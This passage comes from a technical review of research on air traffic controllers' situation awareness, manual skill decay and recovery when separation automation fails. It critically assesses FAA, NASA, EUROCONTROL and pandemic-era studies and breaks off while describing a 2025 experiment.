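One way to test awareness of the traffic is to freeze the simulation, hide the display and ask questions. Willems and Heiney (2002) used this method with 16 certified controllers in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, a study for the FAA. They could not pause the operational computers that ran the simulation, so they asked questions only at the end of each run and varied its length between 33 and 40 minutes. Controllers marked the aircraft they remembered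 on a map and answered questions about them. A position counted as correct if it was within 7 miles.

When the display was frozen, controllers got about 20 per cent of the positions right and fewer of the call signs. They did better on headings, at about 60 per cent, and well on whether aircraft had received their instructions and were following them. These controllers were managing the traffic, so they must have had some idea where the aircraft were. They may not memorise positions because they can see them on the radar display, and freezing the display tests what they remember but not whether they know how to find information. The map was also smaller than the radar display, which may have made it harder to place aircraft accurately.

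A second method is to question controllers during the task, with the display still visible, and time their answers. A controller who knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look replies soon after, and one who has lost track of the traffic has to search. However, the questions add work, and the time also includes reading, searching and responding. Willems and Heiney tried to remove the search by highlighting the two aircraft in question on a copy of the radar display, but controllers then had to reach for a mouse, which slowed their answers.

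Highlighting two aircraft also removes the hardest part of finding a missed conflict, which is knowing which pair to look at. A controller could quickly answer every question about a highlighted pair and still overlook a conflicting pair that was not highlighted.

The third method is to question controllers afterwards, or to replay recorded traffic and question the people watching it. Memory of a changing situation fades quickly, and people tend to tidy up their accounts of what they were thinking. A replay can use real incidents, but the people answering never controlled the aircraft. Researchers can also ask controllers to rate their own awareness, but controllers cannot report what they don't know they missed. Expert observers can see what controllers do but not what they know.

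### Watching without controlling

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 active controllers re-creations of 14 operational errors (the older US term for losses of separation blamed on control). The controllers reported on their awareness and workload twice during the re-creations. Willems and Heiney cite a 1998 paper by the same pair as finding that awareness falls markedly above about 12 to 15 aircraft. Controllers then follow only the aircraft that seem important. The busiest sector in NASA's three-hour runs held 62 aircraft.

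The replays cannot show how much of this comes from watching rather than controlling, because nobody in the study controlled the same traffic. Operational errors are also an unusual sample, since in each one a controller had already lost track of something.

Willems and Truitt (1999) directly compared active control with monitoring in another FAA simulation. Controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios, controlling traffic in some and only monitoring it in others, with about 19 aircraft in the lighter traffic and 24 in the heavier. Their awareness was lower when they monitored, and it fell further as traffic increased. They reported a lower workload when monitoring but did not think their awareness had changed.

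If controllers cannot tell that their picture of the traffic has faded, asking whether they are ready to take over will not reveal it. They may also see no need to spend the first half-minute of a failure looking over the traffic before they act.

The 2002 study tested the effect of adding automation. Controllers worked in pairs, as they often do in busy sectors. The radar controller talked to the aircraft, and the data controller handled coordination and planning and used the new software. The study compared three set-ups: paper flight strips, an electronic list of flights with conflict alerts, and the same list with a map of predicted conflicts and a tool for testing route changes. The sector held about 25 aircraft on average in lighter traffic and 35 in heavier.

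| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Questions about the whole sector, such as which aircraft were not following instructions | Fewer correct answers, as a trend |
| Questions about highlighted pairs | Slower with the electronic list than with the full software, as a trend; neither differed clearly from paper |
| Controllers' rating of their awareness of possible losses of separation | Lower with full software in heavy traffic, as a trend |
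| Expert observer's ratings | No effect |

"Trend" here means that a result would have passed the usual 5 per cent test on its own but failed the stricter test that Willems and Heiney applied because they were testing many measures. They write in their abstract that more automation lowered awareness, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Ten of the 16 controllers missed some of the conditions, and Willems and Heiney replaced the missing data with averages. The observer mostly watched the radar controller, so the lack of an effect on those ratings is weak evidence about the data controller, who was using the software.

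The clearer difference was between the two positions. The same controllers worked both, and they answered significantly more of the sector questions correctly as radar controller than as data controller. The data controller attends to a display and telephone lines as well as the traffic, so monitoring is probably not the whole reason. Still, the finding fits the 1999 result.

### Why watching is different

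People who have been watching a system rather than controlling it intervene more slowly or less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Experiments had found it by 1969, but later studies of controllers build on the account by Endsley and Kiris (1995). They found that people stayed more aware, and were better able to do the task by hand when necessary, if the machine left them involved in the decisions.

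Complacency partly explains why controllers lose awareness of the traffic. Automated systems may also remove feedback, such as the sound of a pilot repeating an instruction. And people have more trouble updating and combining information when they only receive it than when they use it.

This last mechanism can affect even controllers who are diligent and do not trust the software too much. Controllers who tell a crew to stop climbing at 34,000 feet have a reason to remember that aircraft, its height and the aircraft above it, which they lack when the software sends the instruction, even if they look at the screen just as often.

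### Taking away the search

In May 2015, NASA tested a more specific version of this idea, asking whether controllers lose something that helps them resolve conflicts when software finds the conflicts for them. Eight retired controllers, with an average of about 25 years' experience, each worked a single sector in runs of 20 or 60 minutes. Traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, which was the current level, or 22.

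In one condition, controllers looked for conflicts themselves, pressed a key when they found one, and then resolved it. In the other, the radar display hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict. It then showed every aircraft, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and went dark again when no conflicts remained. This design was meant to remove detection from the controller's job completely, and was not proposed as a way to run a sector.

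Mercer and colleagues first pooled all the runs. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds of detection for 59 per cent of the conflicts they had found themselves and 49 per cent of those the software had found. The gap appeared at both traffic levels, and both for level aircraft (61 against 52 per cent) and when at least one was climbing or descending (43 against 36 per cent).

A second analysis weakened this result. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, looked only at the 60-minute runs and added measures of workload and awareness. They asked a yes-or-no question about the traffic about every three minutes and timed the correct answers.

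| 60-minute runs, both traffic levels | Software detects | Controller detects |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions within 30 seconds of detection | 51% | 53% |
| Average time from detection to instruction | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly | 72% | 76% |
| Average time to answer correctly | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Average workload rating, from 1 to 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The advantage of finding the conflict oneself almost disappeared in the long runs, so most of it must have come from the short runs. Mercer and colleagues suggested that controllers were more engaged and less tired in the short runs. The 23-second difference in average time went the other way, though with eight controllers it was not quite statistically significant. The difference in correct answers could also easily be due to chance.

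The only clear sign of lower awareness without the detection task is a one-second difference in answer times. The accuracy scores overstate how much controllers knew, because guessing every answer would get half of them right. A score of 75 per cent is what one would expect from a controller who knew half the answers and guessed the rest.

Resolution time was a poor measure of awareness. Screen recordings showed that controllers who searched for conflicts themselves sometimes delayed an instruction to fit it into a larger plan, so a long resolution time could reflect good planning. When the software did the searching, controllers tended to resolve each conflict soon after it appeared. A resolution time could also be misleadingly short, because the clock started when the controller pressed a key, and a controller who forgot to press it immediately would already have been thinking about the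 conflict.

The blackout also affected which manoeuvres controllers chose. When a controller resolved a conflict by turning an aircraft, the display went dark, and the controller could no longer see when to turn the aircraft back. Controllers could display the traffic manually, but some found this cumbersome. This may explain why they seemed to prefer simpler changes, such as a new altitude, which need no second instruction.

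### How many minutes does it take?

None of these experiments measures this directly, but the movement of traffic limits how long a controller's mental picture can stay accurate. If a controller knew every aircraft's exact position and then stopped looking, an airliner at 480 knots would be more than 7 miles from its remembered position in under a minute, far enough to be marked wrong in the FAA's freeze test. The set of aircraft changes more slowly. In a sector that takes 12 minutes to cross, half the aircraft would be new after six minutes and all of them after 12.

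A controller who keeps watching also keeps updating their mental picture of the traffic, so awareness should fade more slowly and only partially. The 1999 experiment shows that monitoring can produce a deficit within a 30-minute run, but not when in the run it appeared. If people fail to build the picture because they have no use for it, awareness would be low from the start of monitoring instead of fading gradually.

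NASA's researchers collected data that could help to settle how quickly awareness fades. They asked each controller a question every three minutes, or about 20 in an hour, which across eight controllers is enough to look for a decline over time. However, they averaged the answers over the whole run. Traffic also rose and fell during each run, so anyone plotting the answers would have to separate the effect of traffic from that of time.

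There is slightly better evidence on how quickly awareness returns. When one controller relieves another, the newcomer has to build up a picture of the traffic from the display. Willems and Heiney cite a 1992 study by Stein, who found that controllers' eye movements took two to three minutes to settle into a stable pattern after they took over a sector. This is the closest thing to a measured recovery time, but it measures eye movements rather than awareness. Controllers' awareness might be adequate sooner, or it might keep improving after their eye movements have settled.

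A shift handover is also easier than a software failure because the relieving controller knows when it is coming and can get a briefing from the departing colleague. When software fails, no colleague has been following the traffic closely enough to give that briefing. Even so, losses of separation clustered weakly around shift changes in NASA's three-hour runs, so planned handovers may carry some risk too.

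Solving one known conflict takes less time than regaining awareness of all the traffic. In the blackout condition, controllers whose display had just been dark took an average of about 47 seconds across all runs to give their first instruction. Controllers in the FAA's 1992 simulations, who only had to accept a ready-made solution, took about 18 seconds.

In the head-on example, the controller has to give the instruction at least 89 seconds before loss of separation. Since responses took 47 seconds on average, the software would have to point out the conflict about two and a quarter minutes ahead for an average response to be in time. NASA's controllers usually had more than three minutes, so they may not have been hurrying. But they had little else to do, and many responses took longer than the average.

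If the software stops altogether, nothing highlights the conflict, and the controller needs the wider picture of the traffic. Taking two to three minutes to rebuild it would be acceptable if a resolver like NASA's had already removed the conflicts from the next eight minutes of traffic before it failed. At 3x density, if the time grew in proportion to the number of aircraft, rebuilding would take six to nine minutes and use up most or all of that margin. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these studies measured rebuilding in traffic that dense.

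### Vigilance and wandering thoughts

Awareness also depends on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. Di Flumeri and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant declines in vigilance after about ten minutes of a monotonous task. Willems and Heiney list several laboratory studies in which people rated sustained monitoring as hard work, although the controllers in the 1999 experiment and in NASA's blackout condition found their lighter duties less demanding.

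Mind-wandering is a related problem. It is hard to detect from outside because a controller can keep scanning the screen while thinking about something else, so researchers usually ask people afterwards how often it happened.

A vigilant controller may still have poor awareness of the traffic if the software has made all the decisions, just as a car passenger can be wide awake and not know the route. A method that keeps controllers alert may therefore help them notice that something is wrong without helping them decide what to do about it.

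### Handing tasks back when attention falls

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does depending on the state of the person or the task. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that gives controllers more to do when their vigilance drops. The researchers tested it on 14 professional Italian controllers, who supervised simulated arrivals and departures at Munich. Each controller worked two 45-minute scenarios, one with automation fixed at its highest level and one in which the level could change. Each scenario had about 100 aircraft in total, and very few conflicts required action.

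The system estimated vigilance from the brain's electrical activity, recorded by scalp electrodes. Faster rhythms tend to be stronger in alert people and slower ones in drowsy people. Because these patterns differ between people, each controller first did a dull 15-minute monitoring task. The researchers treated the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low, and an algorithm learned which features of the signal separated them. During the test, the algorithm produced a score intended to run from 0 (low) to 1 (high), averaged over 30 seconds.

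Every five minutes, the system used these scores to set the level of automation. If vigilance had been mostly low, the system switched to a mode in which controllers had to act on predicted conflicts and deviations themselves. In this mode, controllers also had a larger sector and questions to answer about the traffic, and the system highlighted any aircraft they had not looked at in the time it took the aircraft to fly 1.5 miles, which is about 22 seconds at 250 knots.

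With adaptive automation, the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.51, and the share of time classed as low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. Di Flumeri and colleagues reported that eye tracking, performance and questionnaires supported the same conclusion.

The brain signal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system used the same score to decide when to change the automation and to measure whether the change worked. During the first five minutes of the calibration task, the researchers asked the controller two questions about the traffic to raise vigilance. The low-automation mode also included questions about the traffic, so part of the improvement may only mean that answering questions produced the brain activity that the algorithm had learned to label "high vigilance".

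The experiment did not compare the system with a simpler alternative, such as handing tasks back on a fixed schedule. Willems and Heiney cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who found that a period of manual control improved later monitoring equally well whether it came at a set time or in response to poor monitoring. If that holds for controllers, a fixed schedule might work as well as the electrode-based system.

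Checks every five minutes are also too infrequent to catch every lapse in time. A controller's attention could drop just after one check and stay low until the next, while the climbing airliner in the earlier example leaves only two minutes. The method would therefore have to prevent lapses in general. In traffic too dense for one person, the software could hand back only part of the work, such as a few pairs of aircraft. The Munich scenarios did not test whether that would be enough to keep the controller aware of the rest of the traffic.

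### A malfunction after eight minutes of manual work

An adaptive system needs a reliable measure of the controller's state. Some of the same researchers looked for one in a later study, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026). They recorded the brain activity of 20 professional controllers handling simulated en-route traffic, including a phase in which the automation malfunctioned, and analysed data from 17 of them. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at a time.

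Each controller worked three eight-minute phases in the same order. The first had advanced tools, including software that adjusted aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts. The second had none of these tools. In the third, the tools returned with faults. The software marked some conflicts as handled when it had done nothing about them, and showed others that made no sense.

The researchers estimated five states from the brain signals: workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort. They then calculated how well each state's past predicted the others and combined the links into a single number. A higher number means that the five states are more closely connected, which the researchers expected to accompany better performance. They also calculated a performance index for each controller:

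performance = (expert's rating ÷ controller's own rating) × (1 ÷ time taken to give that rating)

Neither the brain measure nor the performance index differed significantly between the three phases. Borghini and colleagues suggested that controllers try to do their best whatever the conditions. But the index would be a poor way to detect a malfunction's effect. If two controllers respond equally quickly and an expert gives both a 3 out of 5, one who rates their own work at 2 scores two and a half times as high as one who rates it at 5. Controllers score higher when they rate themselves lower or answer a pop-up question faster, and neither shows whether the aircraft were safe.

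The brain measure correlated with the index over time (*r* = 0.5) and was higher at each controller's best moment than at the worst. Only 16 per cent of the worst moments fell in the malfunction phase, about half the share expected if they were spread evenly. Borghini and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and acknowledged that comparing extreme moments can exaggerate a difference.

The order of the phases also made the malfunction easier to handle. It came directly after eight minutes in which controllers had resolved every conflict without the advanced tools, so they had recently had good reason to build a mental picture of the traffic. To learn about recovery, researchers would have to introduce faults after controllers had supervised the automation for a long time, and record when each controller acted on a conflict that the software had wrongly marked as handled.

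## How quickly do manual control skills decay?

Manual control skills decay more slowly than a controller's picture of the traffic, which can go out of date within minutes but which a few minutes of looking at the display may restore. These skills include finding a conflict among many tracks, judging when and how far to turn an aircraft, and handling several such problems in the right order. An hour of monitoring does not erase them, but months or years without practice may, and a few minutes at the display will not restore them.

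A controller who separated traffic by hand for twenty years may not have a clear picture of the current traffic after an hour of supervising a resolver, while one who trained on the resolver may be following the traffic closely but lack the skill to separate it manually. Nearly all the controllers in the simulations described so far had learned the job by hand, so the results are weak evidence about people who have not separated traffic manually for years, or ever.

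### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explained why automation tends to wear away the skill it relies on as a backup. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge argued that manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to change and when. A former expert who has only been monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner, making a plant's output swing around the target instead of moving it there smoothly in a few steps. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment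 was wrong. Takeovers also happen when something has already gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary work.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems might require the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

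Practice could become rare if software handles most conflicts. At 3x traffic in NASA's first simulation, a conflict arose about every 27 seconds. At that rate, if the software left one conflict in 100 to the controller, the controller would get one about every 45 minutes. If it left one in 10,000, the controller would get one every 75 hours of work, or roughly every three weeks at 25 hours a week.

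Controllers, like operators who steer a process by hand, have to judge how large a correction to make and when to make it. In the head-on example, a 30-degree turn produces a 5-mile gap if the controller gives the instruction 89 seconds before loss of separation. A controller who no longer judges the geometry well and orders a 20-degree turn at the same moment would get a gap of only about 3.6 miles. A 20-degree turn would have been enough if ordered about half a minute earlier.

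The argument is persuasive but includes no rate of decay. The studies of manual skill that Bainbridge cited showed that experience matters by comparing experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but they did not follow skilled people after they stopped practising.

### Looking for decay in controllers

In 1998 a National Research Council panel expected controllers to lose skills that a machine took over, but had no good estimate of how much they would lose. The panel recommended Rose's 1989 model of skill loss as a starting point for estimating how often controllers would need to practise. To fit such a model to controllers, researchers would need to test them before and after periods without practice.

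EUROCONTROL's *Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (Voller and Low, 2004) addresses a related question by presenting a method for predicting which skills a new system would affect. An analyst lists the system's functions, such as extracting information or choosing an action, then uses a set of tables to link these functions to the controller's mental processes, the processes to tasks, and the tasks to skills. If three kinds of automated function affect planning, for example, a tool that performs one of them scores 33 per cent for planning, and one that performs all three scores 100. The analyst sets a cut-off for which effects count and then judges, skill by skill, whether a change is likely.

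Voller and Low tested the method in June 2002, during the last two days of a three-week data link trial in France. They asked seven controllers whether the new system had changed how they used particular skills. All 35 predicted changes were reported by at least one controller, and 26 were reported by four or more. A report from one controller out of seven is weak confirmation, and the controllers also described changes that the method had not predicted. For instance, all seven reported a change in how they used notes and physical cues as reminders.

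These results concern changes in the job, which can increase or reduce the use of a skill. Voller and Low said that two days were too short for a controlled assessment of skill change, and they did not test how well the controllers could still work without data link.

The method also needs care when applied to recovery. Voller and Low noted that if software detected every conflict, controllers might only have to resolve them, which would make conflict detection an obsolete skill. But controllers need that skill when the software misses a conflict. Dropping it from training because nobody uses it in normal work would remove part of the backup for such failures.

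Dutch researchers have come closer to measuring decay directly. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) examined ways to do this in military controllers. Five controllers worked a complex approach control task and a radar approach, in which the controller guides a pilot towards the runway by voice. The researchers collected simulator data, eye movements and the controllers' own assessments. They called the study preliminary, and five people are too few to show how fast controllers in general lose skill.

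### Students who learn with automation

The later generation of operators that Bainbridge described, who never did the job by hand, is hard to study because few such controllers exist. Researchers at California State University, Long Beach, studied something similar in students taking 16-week radar courses.

*The Effects of Early Training with Automation Tools* (Battiste, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared two groups, 24 students in all. For the first half of the course, one group trained in traffic where 75 per cent of aircraft were equipped, meaning they could receive instructions by data link and had conflict alerts and a route planning tool. The other group trained with 25 per cent or none equipped, so those students relied mostly on radio and their own search for conflicts. Both groups then trained in mixed traffic. The researchers tested the students after 8 and 16 weeks with half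 the aircraft equipped, and counted how many altitude instructions the students gave by voice.

| Early experience with the automated tools | Voice instructions at 8 weeks | Voice instructions at 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 56% | 55% |
| A lot | 42% | 59% |

Early training with data link made students use it more at first, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the course. Battiste and colleagues concluded that both groups had come to prefer voice, probably because it is faster. The evidence that the groups converged is stronger than the evidence that they preferred voice. Students had to use voice for half the aircraft, so a student who treated all aircraft alike would give about half of the instructions by voice. The final voice share of 59 per cent had a standard error of 5 points, which is compatible with an even split.

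The students kept practising by hand throughout, so the experiment could not measure skill decay. Its results suggest that early use of automation need not create lasting dependence if students also learn and practise the manual method. Under NASA's arrangement, the software would send routine instructions, and students would have fewer chances to discover that they preferred another way.

Other work does not settle the best order of training. Battiste and colleagues describe an experiment by Vu and others in which some students learned manual skills first and added the tools halfway through, while others learned both from the beginning. Learning both from the beginning led to more efficient traffic management, mainly among weaker students. In Rorie et al. (2011), by contrast, the opinions of 11 students in debriefings pointed towards teaching current procedures first and adding the new tools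 once trainees had the basics. Neither result shows which order would help controllers cope better if the tools failed years later.

Battiste and colleagues also cite a study by Kiken and others in which retired controllers handled traffic more efficiently with manual tools than with the newer ones, with aircraft flying shorter distances. Skills from a long career may last into retirement. But the study compared two sets of tools, and the controllers may have lost some skill with both.

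### The low traffic of 2020 and 2021

Controllers who kept working during the COVID-19 pandemic lost most of their traffic. In Austria, traffic fell to about a quarter of normal by the end of March 2020. Because the number of conflicts varies roughly with the square of traffic, conflicts would have fallen to about one-sixteenth of normal.

Vink (2021), in *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing of Air Traffic Management*, studied staff at Austro Control, Austria's air navigation provider. In July 2020, 94 controllers answered a questionnaire, 28 per cent of those invited. Two-thirds rated their mental workload low or very low, and 40 per cent were worried about skill fade. Vink concluded from the surveys and incident records that technical skills, such as using the radar display and radio, had not degraded, probably because staff had trained in simulators and worked to stay sharp.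 Confidence and resilience had declined, and some staff reported that worry distracted them.

The evidence does not support such a firm conclusion about technical skills. Nobody tested the controllers before and after. Vink writes that about 89 per cent believed they were still performing safely and at a high level, but this figure seems to include the 32 per cent who rated their performance as medium. Controllers are also poor judges of such changes. In the FAA's 1999 simulation, they did not notice that monitoring had lowered their awareness.

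The incident records are also a poor test of skill, because light traffic gives a rusty controller few chances to make a serious mistake. Human factors contributed to incidents about as much as usual between July and December 2020, though some records included references to being "rusty" after long periods away. Several regional airports, however, had more traffic from small aircraft flying under visual rules, which in some cases nearly overloaded the controllers.

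The skills most at risk were probably the ones controllers rarely used. Austro Control (2021) named putting aircraft into holds and managing stacks, in which aircraft circle at different heights while they wait to land. Approach controllers were not using these skills because traffic was too light. An outage can require both at short notice, when the next sector or the airport stops accepting aircraft.

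In *ATM Staff Skills and Knowledge*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Franklin (2020) expected controllers' recent practice to decline, and possibly their competence too if the quiet period lasted. EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021) gave organisations guidance on managing skill decay. Both were precautions based on general knowledge about skill, and neither measured a decline.

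Low traffic during the pandemic was also a milder test of skill decay than automation would be. Controllers still found and resolved every conflict themselves, so they lost practice only on difficult ones. A controller supervising an automated resolver could lose practice on easy and difficult conflicts alike, even while traffic stayed dense.

### Decay in other skills

Better-controlled evidence comes from tasks unlike air traffic control. MITRE (2021) reviewed an experiment in which 465 male undergraduates practised keeping a marker on target for either one hour or eight. The researchers tested them a day, a month, six months, a year or two years later. Longer practice led to better performance, and performance fell as the gap between practice and testing grew. After two years, students who had practised for eight hours did no better than those who had practised for one.

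This suggests that more initial training may not replace later practice. It does not give a figure for controllers, who train for far longer than eight hours and may retain much more. Tracking a marker is also a continuous manual task, closer to flying an aircraft than to choosing which of two aircraft to turn.

*Degradation of Learned Skills* (Sitterley and Berge, 1972), a Boeing study for NASA, tested two skills after gaps of up to six months: flying a simulated launch into orbit by hand, and carrying out emergency procedures. Testing skills separately would also suit controllers, because people may keep one skill while losing another. A similar experiment could measure how well controllers search for conflicts, choose manoeuvres and follow outage procedures.

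A study of skill decay would be hard to run with working controllers, since they would have to stay away from the job for months and could lose the right to do it. Providers could instead test controllers returning from long leave or office work.

### What regulators require

A controller's licence carries ratings for particular kinds of control. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard quoted in its *ATCO recency requirement extension* (2020), a rating becomes invalid when the controller has not used it for a period of up to six months set by the national licensing authority. It stays invalid until the controller shows again that they can do that kind of control.

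This rule applies to controllers who have been away, but it does not set a minimum amount or difficulty of traffic. A controller who supervised automated separation assurance every working day could presumably keep a rating for years without resolving a conflict by hand. The six-month limit is also administrative, and none of the controller studies above shows that skill lasts for six months and then fails.

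During the pandemic, some regulators accepted a certain number of hours at work as enough to maintain competence, even if there was no traffic. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, objected that this complied with the letter of the rules but missed their purpose. It also warned that providers might schedule more staff than the traffic needed so that everyone could collect hours, which would leave each controller with even less to do.

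Holt, Schreiber and colleagues described the same gap between hours and practice among fighter pilots. Pilots on quiet patrols fly regularly but rarely use their combat skills, so a long, uneventful tour can make them less capable. Controllers who monitor reliable software are in a similar position.

Rules on minimum hours partly address skill decay. Under the regulation described in *Minimum Hours in Position*, at most half of the hours a controller spends instructing trainees in live traffic count towards the required total, and hours spent instructing in a simulator do not count. The article also describes a controller who worked operationally only a few days a month and had not done so full time for almost 15 years. The limit reflects the fact that watching someone else control traffic is weaker practice than doing it. Applying a similar discount to hours spent watching software would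 be consistent, but the required total would still not account for how difficult the traffic was.

Regulators relaxed the rules when the pandemic made them hard to meet. ICAO's 2020 document described circumstances in which states might waive the six-month limit, such as a lack of qualified instructors to revalidate controllers. EASA's *Maintenance of ATCO skills* (2021) reports that most EU member states had used a flexibility provision. Controllers in some Gulf states could supplement the required experience with simulator sessions when live traffic was too light, according to a paper on the ICAO website. Oman added self-study and an exam to its proficiency checks. An exam can test whether a controller still knows the procedures, but not whether they can find a conflict in a busy sector within a minute.

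### Practice and refresher training

Simulators can provide the difficult traffic that live work lacks. *Getting ready for regeneration* (2021) describes how NATS, the main British air navigation provider, ran a training programme that year to refresh controllers' skills and rebuild their confidence before traffic returned. Austro Control also used simulator training, and Vink credited it with helping to preserve technical skills. Neither account compares controllers who had the training with similar controllers who did not, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

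According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. For failures that develop too quickly for careful thought, operators can practise a response until it is almost automatic and use it to gain time. After an outage, for example, a controller might immediately ask neighbouring sectors to stop sending aircraft, which requires no search for conflicts. This method is less useful for a missed conflict, because there is no alarm to trigger the response.

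Trainers also cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to learn general strategies and to practise solving problems with incomplete information. For controllers, that could mean exercises in which the software fails unannounced and in a different way each time. Some of the centres that Shorrock and Straeter studied lacked the training or the staff for this.

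Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Research on adaptive automation partly supports this, since a period of manual control improved people's later monitoring. However, that improvement was in monitoring during a session, and none of the controller studies above tested whether such practice maintains manual skill over a year.

Periods of manual control would also be hard to arrange in the traffic that automated separation assurance is meant for. Controllers working manually could not keep up at 3x density, so a provider could not hand a whole sector back to them for practice. Practising on night traffic would be much safer, but Maastricht plans to make it some of the first traffic its software handles alone. If controllers took some of it back, they would practise searching for conflicts and giving instructions, but they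 would still need a simulator to practise in the conditions where they are most likely to struggle.

Ten Hove and colleagues pointed out that training is expensive and sometimes unnecessary, and they wanted to know when skills decay so that each controller could train at the right time. To find out, providers could give every controller in a refresher course a late conflict of similar difficulty before any practice. They could then record how long the controller took to find and resolve it, and how long ago the controller last separated busy traffic by hand.

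## Does more automation make recovery worse?

Refresher training tries to restore skills that automation has left unused. Designers could also prevent some of the loss by leaving more of the work to the controller, but that helps only if people recover better from failures when the automation does less. Many human factors researchers think a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Most laboratory experiments fit this pattern, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for trained operators doing realistic work.

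### Stages and degrees

Researchers commonly divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In air traffic control, a radar display gathers information and a conflict probe analyses it. An aid that suggests a turn helps with the decision, and NASA's resolver also carries out the decision. Within each stage, the machine can do more or less of the work, as on the National Research Council's ten-level scale.

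One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at some stage and no less at any other. This definition ranks systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are, so it can't show that one system is twice as automated as another. It also can't rank two systems when one does more of the analysis and the other more of the deciding.

### What the experiments show together

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Several of the same researchers, including Wickens and Onnasch, later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). According to that paper, an experiment qualified for the meta-analysis if it varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task, along with either performance after an unexpected failure or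 situation awareness before it.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average tau across experiments.

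| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as the degree of automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, unclear in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, unclear in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, unchanged in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, unchanged in 4, better in 2 |

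The evidence that automation helps routine work is much stronger than the evidence that it harms recovery. The harm to recovery was statistically significant in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.03), but a two-tailed test would have given a *p* of about 0.06.

Tau also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A one-second increase in recovery time in one experiment counts the same as a one-minute increase in another, as long as both are statistically significant. Small experiments tend to produce ties, which pull the average towards zero, so the true pattern could be stronger than it appears in the table.

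The analysts found the harm concentrated where automation goes from analysing a situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. In air traffic control, the largest loss would then come in moving from a conflict probe to an aid that suggests resolutions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete failure, and both came from the same group in Berlin.

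In one of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the student had to identify the fault, order the repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Some students worked unaided, and the others had one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed.

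While the aids worked, students did better with one than without, and the size of the benefit depended on the degree of automation. Only those with the most automated aid had trouble going back to manual work. This partly conflicts with the boundary, because the aid that listed the actions was already past it, yet its users had no such trouble. Students sometimes failed to check the advice properly, whichever of the three aids they had. Keeping a person involved in the actions may therefore preserve their ability to take over without making them more likely to notice that they need to.

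An earlier experiment with a similar task had the opposite result. Manzey and colleagues report that Lorenz and others (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated aid recovered better after a complete failure, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. The result is hard to interpret because the two groups worked under different time pressure and practice effects were strong. Still, it suggests that how people use the time automation saves may matter as much as how much is automated.

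The meta-analysis included two experiments on air traffic control. It coded Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study as showing no effect of the degree of automation on any measure, although controllers in that study detected one conflict better without the aid. Sethumadhavan's 2009 comparison of types of automation showed a steep fall in awareness (tau of −0.91), but the meta-analysis included no measure of performance after failure from that study.

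### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

A much larger experiment has since compared two degrees of automation in simulated air traffic control. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students at the University of Western Australia, half with each system. Each student worked three 30-minute scenarios with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. They accepted aircraft, handed them over, and watched for conflicts. To resolve a conflict, they selected the two aircraft, and the software sent one 1,000 feet higher.

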